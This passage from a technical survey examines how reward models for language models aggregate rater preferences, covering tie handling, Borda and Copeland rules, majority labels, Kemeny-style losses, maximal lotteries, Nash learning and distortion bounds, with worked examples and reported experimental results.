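Chen and colleagues derive gradients that link Davidson's model to the Borda count. Each comparison adds the predicted score minus the actual score to the gradient, where a win scores 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0. At the best fit, each response's predicted total therefore equals its actual total, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If every pair comes up equally often, the rewards follow the averaged Borda order. For the five raters, Davidson's model with ν = 1 puts B 0.28 above A, exactly twice the gap when ties count as half-wins. The Rao–Kupper model has no such simple match between totals, because the weight it gives each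 outcome depends on the fitted probabilities. With ν = 3, it puts B 0.42 above A.

Even when all raters share one reward, the treatment of ties affects the size of the learned reward gaps. The table shows the gap a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn, with unlimited data, between two responses whose true rewards differ by 1.

| How raters behave | Tie as half a win | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
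| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Dropping ties recovers the true gap if raters follow Davidson's model, but exaggerates it if they follow Rao and Kupper's. Counting each tie as half a win for each response shrinks the gap in both cases. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that the gap shrinks under the Rao–Kupper model, assuming that raters who must choose between tied responses do so at random. Under this model, the gap shrinks by at most log((1 + ν²)/2ν), or 0.51 when ν is 3, which is large compared with many of the gaps that reward models learn.

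Liu and colleagues use their formula to correct the gaps when training with DPO, even on data without recorded ties. The gains are modest. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the correction raised a very small model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 53.3%, barely better than guessing, to 60.4%. With a larger model, two AI judges preferred responses from the corrected version to those from ordinary DPO in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons they decided.

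### Experiments with tie-aware DPO

Chen and colleagues built both tie models into DPO and tested them on translation and summarization. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Ordinary DPO had to treat one side of each tied pair as the winner, and adding these pairs made its results worse. The two tie-aware versions of DPO, trained on both clear and tied pairs, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the starting model.

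In the same experiment, ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, with no ties, often strongly favored one of two new translations that were nearly equal in quality. Its reward gaps on these pairs averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13.2. The Rao–Kupper version reduced the standard deviation to 1.3.

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) built a similar Rao–Kupper version of DPO and tested it on two datasets. One uses GPT-4's quality scores and treats equal scores as ties. The other contains human judgments from Chatbot Arena. The table shows how accurately a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model predicted preferences in held-out pairs.

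| Training data | Ordinary DPO | With a tie outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 scores, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 scores, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Human judgments, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Human judgments, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

The best support for using ties comes from the human data, where the tie-aware method scored 1.7 points higher with ties included. But these are small differences between single figures. On six other benchmarks, the Mistral model's largest advantage over ordinary DPO, 71.0 to 66.2 on average, came with no ties in the training data, so that gain must be due to the margin by which the method requires a winner to lead.

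Liu and colleagues had two AI models look for ties in more than 160,000 pairs of responses. One found 847 and the other 3,553, so the number of ties depends heavily on the judge. Tie-aware training helped most when the training data contained only tied pairs. This case is unusual, and ordinary DPO can learn little from it except arbitrary choices.

The main comparison in all three papers is with ordinary DPO that treats one response in each tied pair as the winner. A developer deciding whether to adopt a tie-aware model would also want a comparison with half-wins, which need no new model and keep the link to the Borda count.

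Ties can also teach a model which features not to reward. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take a preferred response, change a feature that shouldn't affect its quality, and add the two versions to the DPO data as a tie, with each equally likely to be the winner. If the model gives both versions the same reward, the tie has no effect. If the rewards differ by 2, the tie pushes them together almost eight times as strongly as if they differed by 0.2. Training on the ties with the largest gaps reduced the model's reliance on irrelevant features about as much as training on a larger random selection did. Some ties don't help, because reducing reliance on one feature can increase reliance on another.

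### What a tie can mean

Two responses can each have a 50% win rate against the other because raters find them equally good, because raters are unsure which is better, or because half prefer one and half prefer the other, possibly with strong views on both sides. Counting a tie as half a win does not distinguish between these cases.

Tang and colleagues looked for the causes of draws in Chatbot Arena. Draws were 37% more likely on questions that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy, and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' overall ratings made little difference. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results, including draws, by about 1% to 3%. Leaving out the same number of results at random did not produce this improvement.

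This is evidence against using draws to rate models, but not against using them to train reward models. If two models both answer an easy question correctly, the draw is little evidence of which model is better overall. But it does show that the two answers deserve similar rewards, which is what a reward model needs to learn.

Asking a judge to rank the same responses again helps detect uncertainty. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts five times, with the responses reshuffled each time. GPT-4 could mark responses as equal, but its rankings still changed a great deal. Only 8.4% of the top responses came top all five times. Devine added up each response's Borda points over the five rankings and trained a model on the responses with the highest and lowest totals for each prompt. In five of six languages, training on only the half of the prompts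 with the most consistent rankings worked at least as well as training on all of them.

To detect disagreement between people, a developer needs several raters, some of whom judge the same pair more than once, because repeated judgments from one judge can't reveal it.

| Reason for the 50% | Same rater, asked again | Different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Says "tie" again | Mostly say "tie" |
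| Uncertainty | Often changes the answer | Vary much as one rater does |
| Disagreement | Makes the same choice | Make opposite choices |

A developer can also slightly improve one of the tied responses, for example by correcting a small error. A rater who found the two exactly equal should now prefer the corrected one. If the rater still ties them, they may not have noticed the change, or may find the responses too different to compare closely.

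More judgments of the same pair are most useful when raters are uncertain, because their errors tend to average out. When raters disagree, more judgments only measure the split more precisely. Tie-aware models don't separate these cases either. For a given ν, ten ties affect the rewards in Davidson's model exactly as five wins for each side do. In the Rao–Kupper model, ten ties pull the two rewards together twice as strongly as five wins for each side, but the effect is in the same direction. A developer has to keep the raters' separate answers to tell a contested pair from one with an unimportant difference.

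## Adding points or counting majorities when raters disagree

When several raters judge the same pair of responses, a developer can train on every rater's answer or only on the majority's choice. For the five raters, the method used determines which response ranks first.

| Response | Majority contests won | Pairwise judgments won |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

The *Copeland rule* ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, regardless of margin, so it puts B first. The Borda count puts A first because A beats C by 5 to 0, while B beats each of the others by only 3 to 2.

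### Majority labels before training

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI projects take the majority vote on each pair before fitting a reward model and treat the disagreement as noise. The proof that fitted rewards follow the Borda order uses only the number of comparisons each response wins, provided every pair comes up equally often. After the vote, each pair has one label, so a response's wins are the majority contests it won, and the fitted rewards follow the Copeland order instead, even if the loss and the rest of the training stay the same.

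Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* and show what it guarantees when every rater ranks all the responses. A reward model fitted to majority labels puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one. It also puts first any response that more than half the raters rank first. If the majority preferences form a consistent order, the model reproduces that order, and it never reverses a unanimous preference. The Borda count guarantees only that it won't reverse a unanimous preference. The proof assumes that each response can take any reward. Xiao and colleagues note that for linear rewards, only the guarantee about a consistent majority order holds.

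A Condorcet winner wins all its majority labels, so its fitted reward rises without limit unless training includes a small penalty on squared rewards. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squares, for example, the three labels from the five raters give B a reward of 1.76, A zero and C −1.76. B leads A by as much as A leads C, although the raters preferred B to A by only 3 to 2 and preferred A to C unanimously. A smaller penalty would widen both gaps. Later training weighs these gaps against the KL penalty, so majority labels can push a language model hard toward a response that won narrowly.

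Majority labels do make the top position more stable. Three extra copies of A were enough to put B ahead in the Borda count, but B wins all its majority contests no matter how many copies of A or C are added. Uneven sampling of pairs doesn't matter either, as long as B is compared with every other response and the penalty is small enough.

An even number of raters can split equally, leaving no majority to record. If the developer drops such pairs, the responses no longer appear in the same number of comparisons, and the fit may differ from the Copeland order. Counting the split as half a win for each response avoids this.

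### One rater per pair, or a small panel

Xiao and colleagues also consider the common case where only one rater judges each pair. That rater's label is then the majority, so the reward model ranks highest any response that wins all its labels. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice despite the Borda count's known faults.

The explanation is weaker than it sounds, because the response that wins the recorded labels need not be the one that most people prefer. Suppose a different rater, drawn at random from the five, judges each of the three pairs. A comes first by winning both of its labels 40% of the time, while B, the Condorcet winner of the whole group, does so 36% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three rewards are equal. On average, A wins 70% of its labels and B wins 60%, the same rates as in the full set of fifteen judgments.

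The labels for each InstructGPT prompt recorded one contractor's ranking of all the responses, so they could not form a cycle. Across similar prompts, the reward model learned from every contractor's votes rather than from a majority verdict.

Small panels have a similar limitation. Suppose 60% of a large population ranks the responses B, A, C and 40% ranks them A, C, B, as in the group of five. For each pair of responses, a developer asks many new panels of three people which they prefer and records each panel's majority answer. The panels prefer B to each of the other responses 64.8% of the time, and they always prefer A to C. A's average win rate is 67.6% and B's is 64.8%, so A still gets the higher reward. With panels of five, B's average win rate rises to 68.3% and A's falls to 65.9%, so B gets the higher reward.

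The tipping point is a share of two thirds. Taking a majority within each panel exaggerates the population's preferences, but the fit still adds up the results across panels. To get the Copeland order reliably, the developer must combine all the votes on a pair into one label or use large panels.

### Ranked pairs in OpenAssistant

The Copeland rule often gives ties when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose eleven raters rank three responses. Five rank them X, Y, Z, four rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by 7 to 4, Y beats Z by 9 to 2, and Z beats X by 6 to 5. Each response wins one contest, so a reward model fitted to the majority labels gives all three the same reward. The Borda count puts Y first with 13 points, against 12 for X and 8 for Z.

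*Ranked pairs*, a rule that Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, uses the size of each majority to break the cycle. It accepts the majority results one at a time, from the largest majority to the smallest, and skips any result that would complete a cycle. Here it accepts Y over Z and then X over Y. It skips Z over X, which has the smallest majority, and gives the order X, Y, Z. The five raters' rankings produce no cycle, so ranked pairs accepts every result and puts B first.

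OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that built an open dataset for training chatbots, used a variant of this rule. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages from more than 13,500 volunteers. Several volunteers independently ranked the replies to the same message, and the project merged their rankings into one. The project said it did this because human preferences vary too much to rely on any single person when the goal is a generally capable assistant.

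The merged order doesn't include the margins behind it. A developer who splits X, Y, Z into pairs for training gets three labels of equal weight, even though nine of the eleven raters support Y over Z, seven support X over Y, and only five support X over Z. The last label contradicts a majority, but the developer can't tell this from the merged order.

OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers to put accuracy and helpfulness first and not to rank replies by personal beliefs. To the extent that volunteers complied, they disagreed about quality rather than values, which makes it easier to justify merging their rankings into one.

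### Losses designed to imitate voting rules

A developer can also change the loss instead of the labels. One such loss targets the *Kemeny rule*, which chooses the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. For the five raters, the order B, A, C contradicts four of the fifteen judgments and A, B, C contradicts five, so B comes first.

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose a smooth version of this count, called Soft Kemeny:

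$$\text{loss} = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}}{\tau}\right)$$

The temperature τ controls how abruptly the Soft Kemeny loss changes when two responses swap order. This loss never exceeds 1, while the logistic loss keeps growing as the rejected response's reward rises further above the preferred one's, reaching about 10 when the gap is 10. As τ approaches zero, each judgment adds 1 to the Soft Kemeny loss if the rewards contradict it and 0 otherwise, so the total becomes the Kemeny count. An and colleagues prove that the best fits then approach a Kemeny order, or the nearest order to one that the reward model can represent.

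Their second loss, Soft Copeland, is

$$\text{loss} = -\tanh\!\left[k\left(\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\right)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$$

where Δ is the preferred response's lead, *k* sets how quickly the first term levels off, and λ keeps the rewards finite. An and colleagues show that for a single pair, this loss favors the majority's choice. They also show that with the rewards held fixed, the first term approaches a count of wins minus losses.

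Neither result shows that the fitted order over many responses is the Copeland order, and in general it isn't. When *k* is very large and λ very small, each judgment adds −1 to the loss if the rewards agree with it and +1 if they don't. The loss is then twice the number of contradicted judgments minus a constant, so it is lowest at a Kemeny order. For the eleven raters, that order would put X first, although the Copeland rule gives a three-way tie. To imitate the Copeland rule, a developer would still have to take the majority vote before training.

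An and colleagues tested both losses on simulated preferences among five, seven or nine options, with one free reward per option. They report that the Bradley–Terry loss often missed the Copeland winner when preferences were cyclic or nearly tied. Soft Copeland found it when the majorities were stable, and Soft Kemeny came consistently closer to the Kemeny order. When the simulated raters had different hidden preferences, Soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner if there was one.

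The Bradley–Terry fit also stayed far from the Kemeny order when the options had consistent utilities, which is hard to explain by voting rules. If the chance of winning depends only on those utilities, Borda and Kemeny give the same order, so a well-trained fit should have produced it. Some of the reported advantage may therefore come from how the models were trained. The experiments involved no language model and no human judgments.

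Soft Kemeny is not convex, so training can stall before it reaches the best order. When all rewards start equal, its first step follows each response's wins minus losses, as in the Borda count. For the five raters, with τ at 1 and small training steps, A first moves ahead of B by about 0.24 and B overtakes it only later, so stopping early would leave A, the Borda winner, on top.

### Keeping the cycle

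No set of rewards can reproduce a majority cycle, so a single reward has to break the cycle or flatten it.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates the error this causes from the error that arises when a reward model's representation doesn't distinguish between some responses. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, more detailed representations reduced the second error but exposed more of the inconsistency. The total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail. This is probably not a reason to prefer coarse representations. If a finer representation keeps everything in the coarser one, the reward model's best possible fit can't be worse, because the model doesn't have to use the extra detail.

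A *maximal lottery* avoids the problem by assigning probabilities to the responses instead of ranking them. The probabilities are set so that no response or mixture of responses beats a random draw from the lottery on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For the eleven raters, the margins are 3 for X over Y, 7 for Y over Z and 1 for Z over X, so the lottery chooses X with probability 7/11, Y with probability 1/11 and Z with probability 3/11.

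| Rule | Five raters | Eleven raters |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | A | Y |
| Copeland rule | B | three-way tie |
| Ranked pairs | B | X |
| Kemeny rule | B | X |
| Maximal lottery | B every time | X 64%, Z 27%, Y 9% |

Y wins the Borda count but has the lowest probability in the lottery. Most of its points come from its 9-to-2 win over Z, but in the lottery that large margin raises the probability of X, which beats Y. Oddly, if X beat Y by a larger margin and the other margins stayed the same, X's probability would fall and Z's would rise.

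*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model toward such a lottery. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts what share of people prefer the first. Training compares the language model's responses with those from versions of itself and makes the winning responses more likely. The target is a Nash equilibrium, where no other way of responding would win more than half the time. Developers usually add a KL penalty for each side, based on how far it has moved from the starting model. The method's welfare guarantees depend on how strongly raters care. Exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can, even when the differences are tiny.

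*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* compares the two approaches on a small language model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. The prompt asks for a favorite color, and 2,048 simulated comparisons follow the five-rater rankings, with red, blue and green replacing A, B and C. The researchers trained one copy of the model with a reward model and reinforcement learning, and another with a form of Nash learning. The first answered red almost every time and the second answered blue. When the researchers removed green, the first model switched to blue, just as removing C reverses the Borda result.

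This is the most direct evidence so far that the Borda result extends to a language model's behavior. The setup used only one prompt and three one-word answers, and both the order and the flip match the theory.

In a third test, the preferences formed an even cycle. Nash learning produced each color about a third of the time, while ordinary training settled on green. The three colors have equal Borda counts, so random differences in the sample or the training must have decided the winner. A stronger KL penalty would have kept the model closer to its original mix of answers, but that mix reflects the text it was trained on rather than the raters' preferences.

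Cycles are probably uncommon when raters compare only a few responses. If many raters rank three responses at random, the majorities form a cycle about 9% of the time. The chance grows with the number of responses, and Xiao and colleagues cite a result that it approaches certainty with just three raters.

### Broad acceptability and noisy judgments

The main argument for adding points is that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical Borda winner as a compromise that no group of raters strongly objects to. In the five-rater example, the compromise is response A, which nobody ranks last.

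A second argument rests on the assumption that disagreement comes from error. The Marquis de Condorcet assumed that there is a true order of the candidates and that each pairwise judgment is right with the same probability, independently of the others. H. Peyton Young showed in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988) that if this probability is only slightly above one half, the Borda winner is the candidate most likely to be the best.

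The five raters illustrate why. The two orders that put A first contradict 5 and 6 of the fifteen judgments, while the two that put B first contradict 4 and 9. If judgments are very noisy, all four orders remain plausible, and A is more likely to be best because both of its orders fit fairly well. As judgments become more reliable, the best-fitting order, which puts B first, increasingly outweighs the others. B becomes more likely to be best than A once each judgment is right more than about 59% of the time.

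InstructGPT's raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If all their disagreement came from independent errors and every comparison were equally hard, each judgment would be right about 84% of the time. Under Condorcet's assumptions, that level of accuracy favors B. But raters probably make more errors when two responses are close in quality, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In that case, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the most likely rewards, and it ranks A first. The argument from noise therefore depends on both which comparisons are noisy and how noisy they are.

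The Borda count also has an advantage when a model predicts people's rankings. In *virtual democracy*, a computer learns a model of each participant's preferences and holds an election among the models whenever a decision comes up. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), by Anson Kahng and colleagues, proves that the Borda count is robust to errors in the predicted rankings, while rules that always follow a consistent set of majorities are not.

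Suppose a large population has the same 60–40 split as the five raters, and a model predicts each person's full ranking correctly 38% of the time. A predicted ranking becomes half as likely with each swap of neighboring responses that separates it from the true one. B's supporters rank A directly below B, so one swap can reverse the two. A's supporters rank C between A and B, so reversing A and B takes at least two swaps. The errors therefore reduce B's support more than A's, and only 49.5% of the predicted rankings put B above A, compared with 60% of the true ones. A slight majority of the predicted rankings now wrongly favors A over B, but the Borda order is still A, B, C.

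WeBuildAI, a framework that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, applied the idea for a nonprofit that distributes donated food. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that each stakeholder's model ranks the options and the Borda count combines the rankings. The paper suggests that AI systems built from many people's models could make decisions the same way, though its own systems don't. Such a system would pick the option with the most points directly, without fitting a reward to the points.

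### Blandness and overruled groups

Borda counts reward broad acceptability, so they can favor bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. This is the traditional objection to them, but majority rules can have the same effect. Suppose four equally large groups of raters each have a different favorite, and all put the same cautious answer second. The cautious answer beats each favorite by three to one, so it wins under Copeland as well as Borda. Only a rule that gives much more weight to first-place rankings would choose one of the favorites.

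The more specific objection to the Borda count is that it can overrule a majority. With three responses, it can reject the first choice of anything up to two thirds of the raters. In general, suppose a share *q* of raters puts B first and A second, while everyone else puts A first and B last. With *m* responses, A gets more points whenever

$$q < \frac{m-1}{m}$$

With four responses, A can outscore B even when almost 75% of raters rank B first. With nine, the most that InstructGPT's contractors ranked at once, that share rises to almost 89%. These cases are extreme because the minority must rank every other response between A and B. But the developer chooses how many responses to show, and adding weak ones gives the minority more responses to place between the two.

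Majority rules have the opposite problem. If 51% of raters prefer one of two responses, that response wins under Copeland, and a maximal lottery always chooses it. With only two responses, the Borda count does the same. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that the other 49% have no influence, and that a tiny shift in opinion can completely reverse the model's behavior. Their objection applies without a KL penalty, which would soften the change.

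Kim and colleagues propose that a response's probability should reflect the share of raters who rank it first. The simplest way to do this is to pick a rater at random and use that person's first choice. But that requires knowing the first choices, which generally can't be worked out from pairwise counts. They therefore find which shares are consistent with the counts and base the probabilities on those. For the five raters, the counts determine the shares. Nobody prefers C to A, so nobody ranks C first. Only 40% prefer A to B, so at most 40% can rank A first, and at most 60% can rank B first. The shares must add up to 100%, so a proportional model would give A 40% of the time and B 60%.

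### Misreporting

Raters can easily manipulate the Borda count by ranking a strong rival last. Two of B's supporters could do this to A without changing their first choice, and A's supporters couldn't respond by lowering B, because they already rank it last. One rater can take more points from a rival when the ranking is longer. Moving a rival from second place to last among nine responses takes seven points from it, as many as seven other raters could take by each reversing one comparison.

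Under the Copeland rule, B wins without any misreporting, and A's two supporters can't prevent it. But raters can sometimes gain by misreporting when there is a cycle. In the example with eleven raters, ranked pairs chooses X, the last choice of the four who rank the responses Y, Z, X. If those four pretend to prefer Z to Y, Z beats both of its rivals by 6 to 5 and becomes the Condorcet winner, so they get their second choice instead of their last. The same misreport works against the Kemeny rule and the maximal lottery. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that every rule that picks a single winner from three or more possible ones can be manipulated, unless one voter decides the result alone.

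Kim and colleagues prove that neither the Borda count nor a maximal lottery limits a group's gain from misreporting according to the group's size. Under either method, a group that is not the whole population can sometimes make its favorite certain to win. Their own method sets a limit that rises with the group's share of the raters. Raters still have an incentive to misreport, but a small group can't control the outcome. Other researchers have designed training methods under which each rater does best by telling the truth.

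OpenAssistant's volunteers had more reason to rank dishonestly than paid contractors usually do, because they also wrote replies and earned leaderboard points when others ranked those replies highly. The project gave its moderators a "Trollboard", a list of the users with the most reports and negative ratings. It can catch spam and abuse, but a rater who puts a rival's good reply last out of self-interest looks much like one who sincerely dislikes it.

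## How strongly raters care

A ranking shows which responses a rater prefers, but not by how much. Suppose ten raters rank three responses, P, Q and R. Six rank them P, Q, R; three rank them Q, R, P; and one ranks them R, Q, P. Q wins the Borda count with 13 points, against 12 for P and 5 for R. The table adds how much each response is worth to each rater (its utility), using values from an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

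| Raters | Utility of P | Utility of Q | Utility of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

These Borda scores count a response's comparison with itself as half a win. On average, P is worth more than twice as much as Q, but a reward model fitted to these raters' comparisons would give Q the highest reward.

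Counting majorities works better here only by luck. It picks P because six of the ten raters prefer P to each alternative. If P were worth 3.1 instead of 10 to those six, every ranking would stay the same and it would still pick P, even though P's average utility would be 1.86, the lowest of the three.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average utility from comparisons alone. Suppose one response is worth 0 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. If those values were 1 and −3 instead, the average would be −1. The raters split evenly in both cases, so any method must give the same answer in both, however many comparisons it collects, and that answer is wrong in at least one of them.

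The proof assumes that raters always choose the response worth more to them. If they sometimes choose the other one, and more often when the two are close in value, win rates carry some information about strength of preference. Shirali and colleagues prove that this is still not enough when the comparisons are anonymous and raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one describes. Halpern and colleagues note an exception where each extra point of utility raises the chance of winning by the same amount. Averaging win rates would then amount to averaging utilities, so the Borda order would match the order of average utility. Bradley–Terry instead uses a logistic curve, which flattens as the difference in utility grows, so large differences count for too little.

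### When the two orders agree

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the Borda order does match the order of average utility. A response's utility to a random rater differs from its average over all raters by some amount. This difference must follow the same distribution for every response and be independent between responses. There is also a technical requirement, which normal and uniform distributions meet. Of any two responses, the one with the higher average then wins most direct comparisons between them and does at least as well as the other against any third response.

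In the example, P's remainder is either 4 or −6, while R's is always zero, so the condition fails. It will often fail in practice too, because some responses divide people more than others, and because a rater who likes long answers tends to like all of them, which means the remainders aren't independent. The two orders agree whenever the condition holds, but they can also agree when it fails.

### Percentiles in place of utilities

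As noted earlier, the Borda score averages a response's percentile over the raters. If $u_i(y)$ is the utility of response *y* to rater *i*, and $F_i$ turns that utility into a percentile (with ties counting half), then

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over raters of } F_i(u_i(y))$$

while average utility leaves out the $F_i$. For the six raters who rank P first, its percentile is 0.83. For the other four it is 0.17, which gives the average of 0.57. Raising P's utility from 3.1 to 10 changes none of these numbers.

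If a rater's utilities are roughly normally distributed, most of the compression happens at the extremes. A response one standard deviation above the average is at the 84th percentile. The next standard deviation adds only 14 percentage points, and the one after that adds 2.

Ignoring how strongly raters care harms people who have a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 3.2 points, but the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons against the answer that omits it, so training would remove the information.

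Compression also protects the majority from a few people with extreme preferences. Under average utility, a small group that cares enough can outweigh everyone else, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to it could be dangerous. Average utility also requires a common unit, so that a 10 from one person means as much as a 10 from another. Percentiles meet this requirement by giving every rater the same scale.

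The Borda count can also lower average utility by favoring compromise responses. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of rater judge summaries of different lengths.

| Type of rater | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda score. If each type of rater chooses as the Bradley–Terry model describes, a medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative. Its fitted reward is then only 0.013 higher, so later training would hardly favor it. If raters always chose the summary worth more to them, it would win two thirds of the time, and training would favor it substantially.

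### Mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. One version outputs an average and a spread, and another outputs a probability for each of ten possible scores. A wide distribution is a sign that raters judged similar responses by different standards. A developer can then rank responses cautiously, using a score near the bottom of each distribution, so that a disputed response ranks below one that everybody finds acceptable.

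They tested this by training models on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels described earlier. The table shows how often each model scored a jailbroken answer (a harmful answer to a prompt designed to trick the AI) above a safe one. The last column shows how often each model's scores matched human judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Prefers jailbroken answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
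|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, ranked cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best version ranked the jailbroken answer higher in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. The improvement comes from the cautious ranking, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when ranked by their averages. The distributions did reflect the conflict between the two standards. In the first version, the response text accounted for 53% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on both kinds of label, but for 89% with helpfulness labels alone and 77% with harmlessness labels alone.

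The experiment used reward models built on Llama 2 7B, a small model by today's standards, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with them. When GPT-3.5 relabeled data by the same standard as the original human raters, it agreed with them only 63% of the time.

Cautious ranking also does not recover average utility. In the example with ten raters, the worst outcomes are 0 for P, 1 for Q and 2 for R, so ranking by the worst outcome gives R, Q, P, the reverse of the order by average utility. Caution makes more sense when one of the responses could do serious harm.

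Later work applies similar caution when a model chooses its answer, without retraining it. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, score several candidate answers and pick the one with the highest value of

$$V(y) = -\frac{1}{c}\log\left(\text{average of } e^{-c\,R_i(y)}\right)$$

where $R_i(y)$ is rater *i*'s score and a larger *c* gives more weight to low scores. With *c* = 1, an answer that everyone scores 5 has a value of 5. An answer that half the raters score 8 and half score 2 has the same average but a value of only 2.7.

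Developers rarely have several human scores for a new answer, so Zou and colleagues estimate disagreement from how much a reward model's scores change under small perturbations. On the prompts with the most disagreement, people gave the chosen answers higher average scores than the baseline's answers, with less spread. This supports the general idea, but the study measured satisfaction rather than resistance to jailbreaks, so it does not show whether the 2023 result holds for newer models.

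### How much average utility training can lose

*Distortion* measures how much utility is lost by not knowing how strongly people care. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility a training method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose up to half of the achievable utility.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate distortion under three main assumptions. Every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each person chooses as the Bradley–Terry model describes, based on their own utilities, and prefers response *i* to response *j* with probability σ(η(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)). The number η is the same for everyone and sets how reliably people choose what they value more. Finally, the number of comparisons is unlimited. The bounds depend on

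$$D = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below *D* when there are many responses. Nash learning, which trains a model to win comparisons against other versions of itself, achieves exactly *D*. A reward model without a KL penalty leads to the Borda winner, whose distortion is greater than *D* but at most *D*².

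| Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Reward model, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The bounds get worse as people choose more reliably, because mistakes are the only clue to how strongly they care. For large η, the reward model's distortion is at least about η, which is about twice that of Nash learning.

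The proofs bound the logistic curve between straight lines. If the curve were itself a straight line, averaging win rates would work perfectly, and *D* measures how far it departs from one. Nash learning produces a mix of responses that no alternative, including the best response, beats on average, so the error from this departure enters once. The Borda count compares its winner with the best response only indirectly, through their results against the pool of alternatives, so the error enters twice.

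Some loss is unavoidable. In the 99% row, for example, 19% of people might value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it raises their chance of choosing the response they prefer only from 50% to 99%, while the majority's preference raises theirs from 50% to 61%, so every pair splits almost evenly. The minority's favorite has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. A slight adjustment to the shares would make the splits exactly even, and then no method could identify the favorite.

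Limiting how far the model can move from its starting point can greatly increase the distortion of reward models. Gölz and colleagues describe a case in which the starting model almost never writes a popular response, so the trained model can realistically choose only between two others. One is worth a little to most people, and the other is worth a lot to a tiny minority. Nearly all comparisons are between one of these two and the popular response. The minority's favorite wins slightly more of them than the other does, so it gets the higher reward. In cases like this, distortion can grow exponentially with η. If the two responses in each pair aren't drawn independently, η doesn't bound distortion at all. Nash learning's bound remains *D* in every case.

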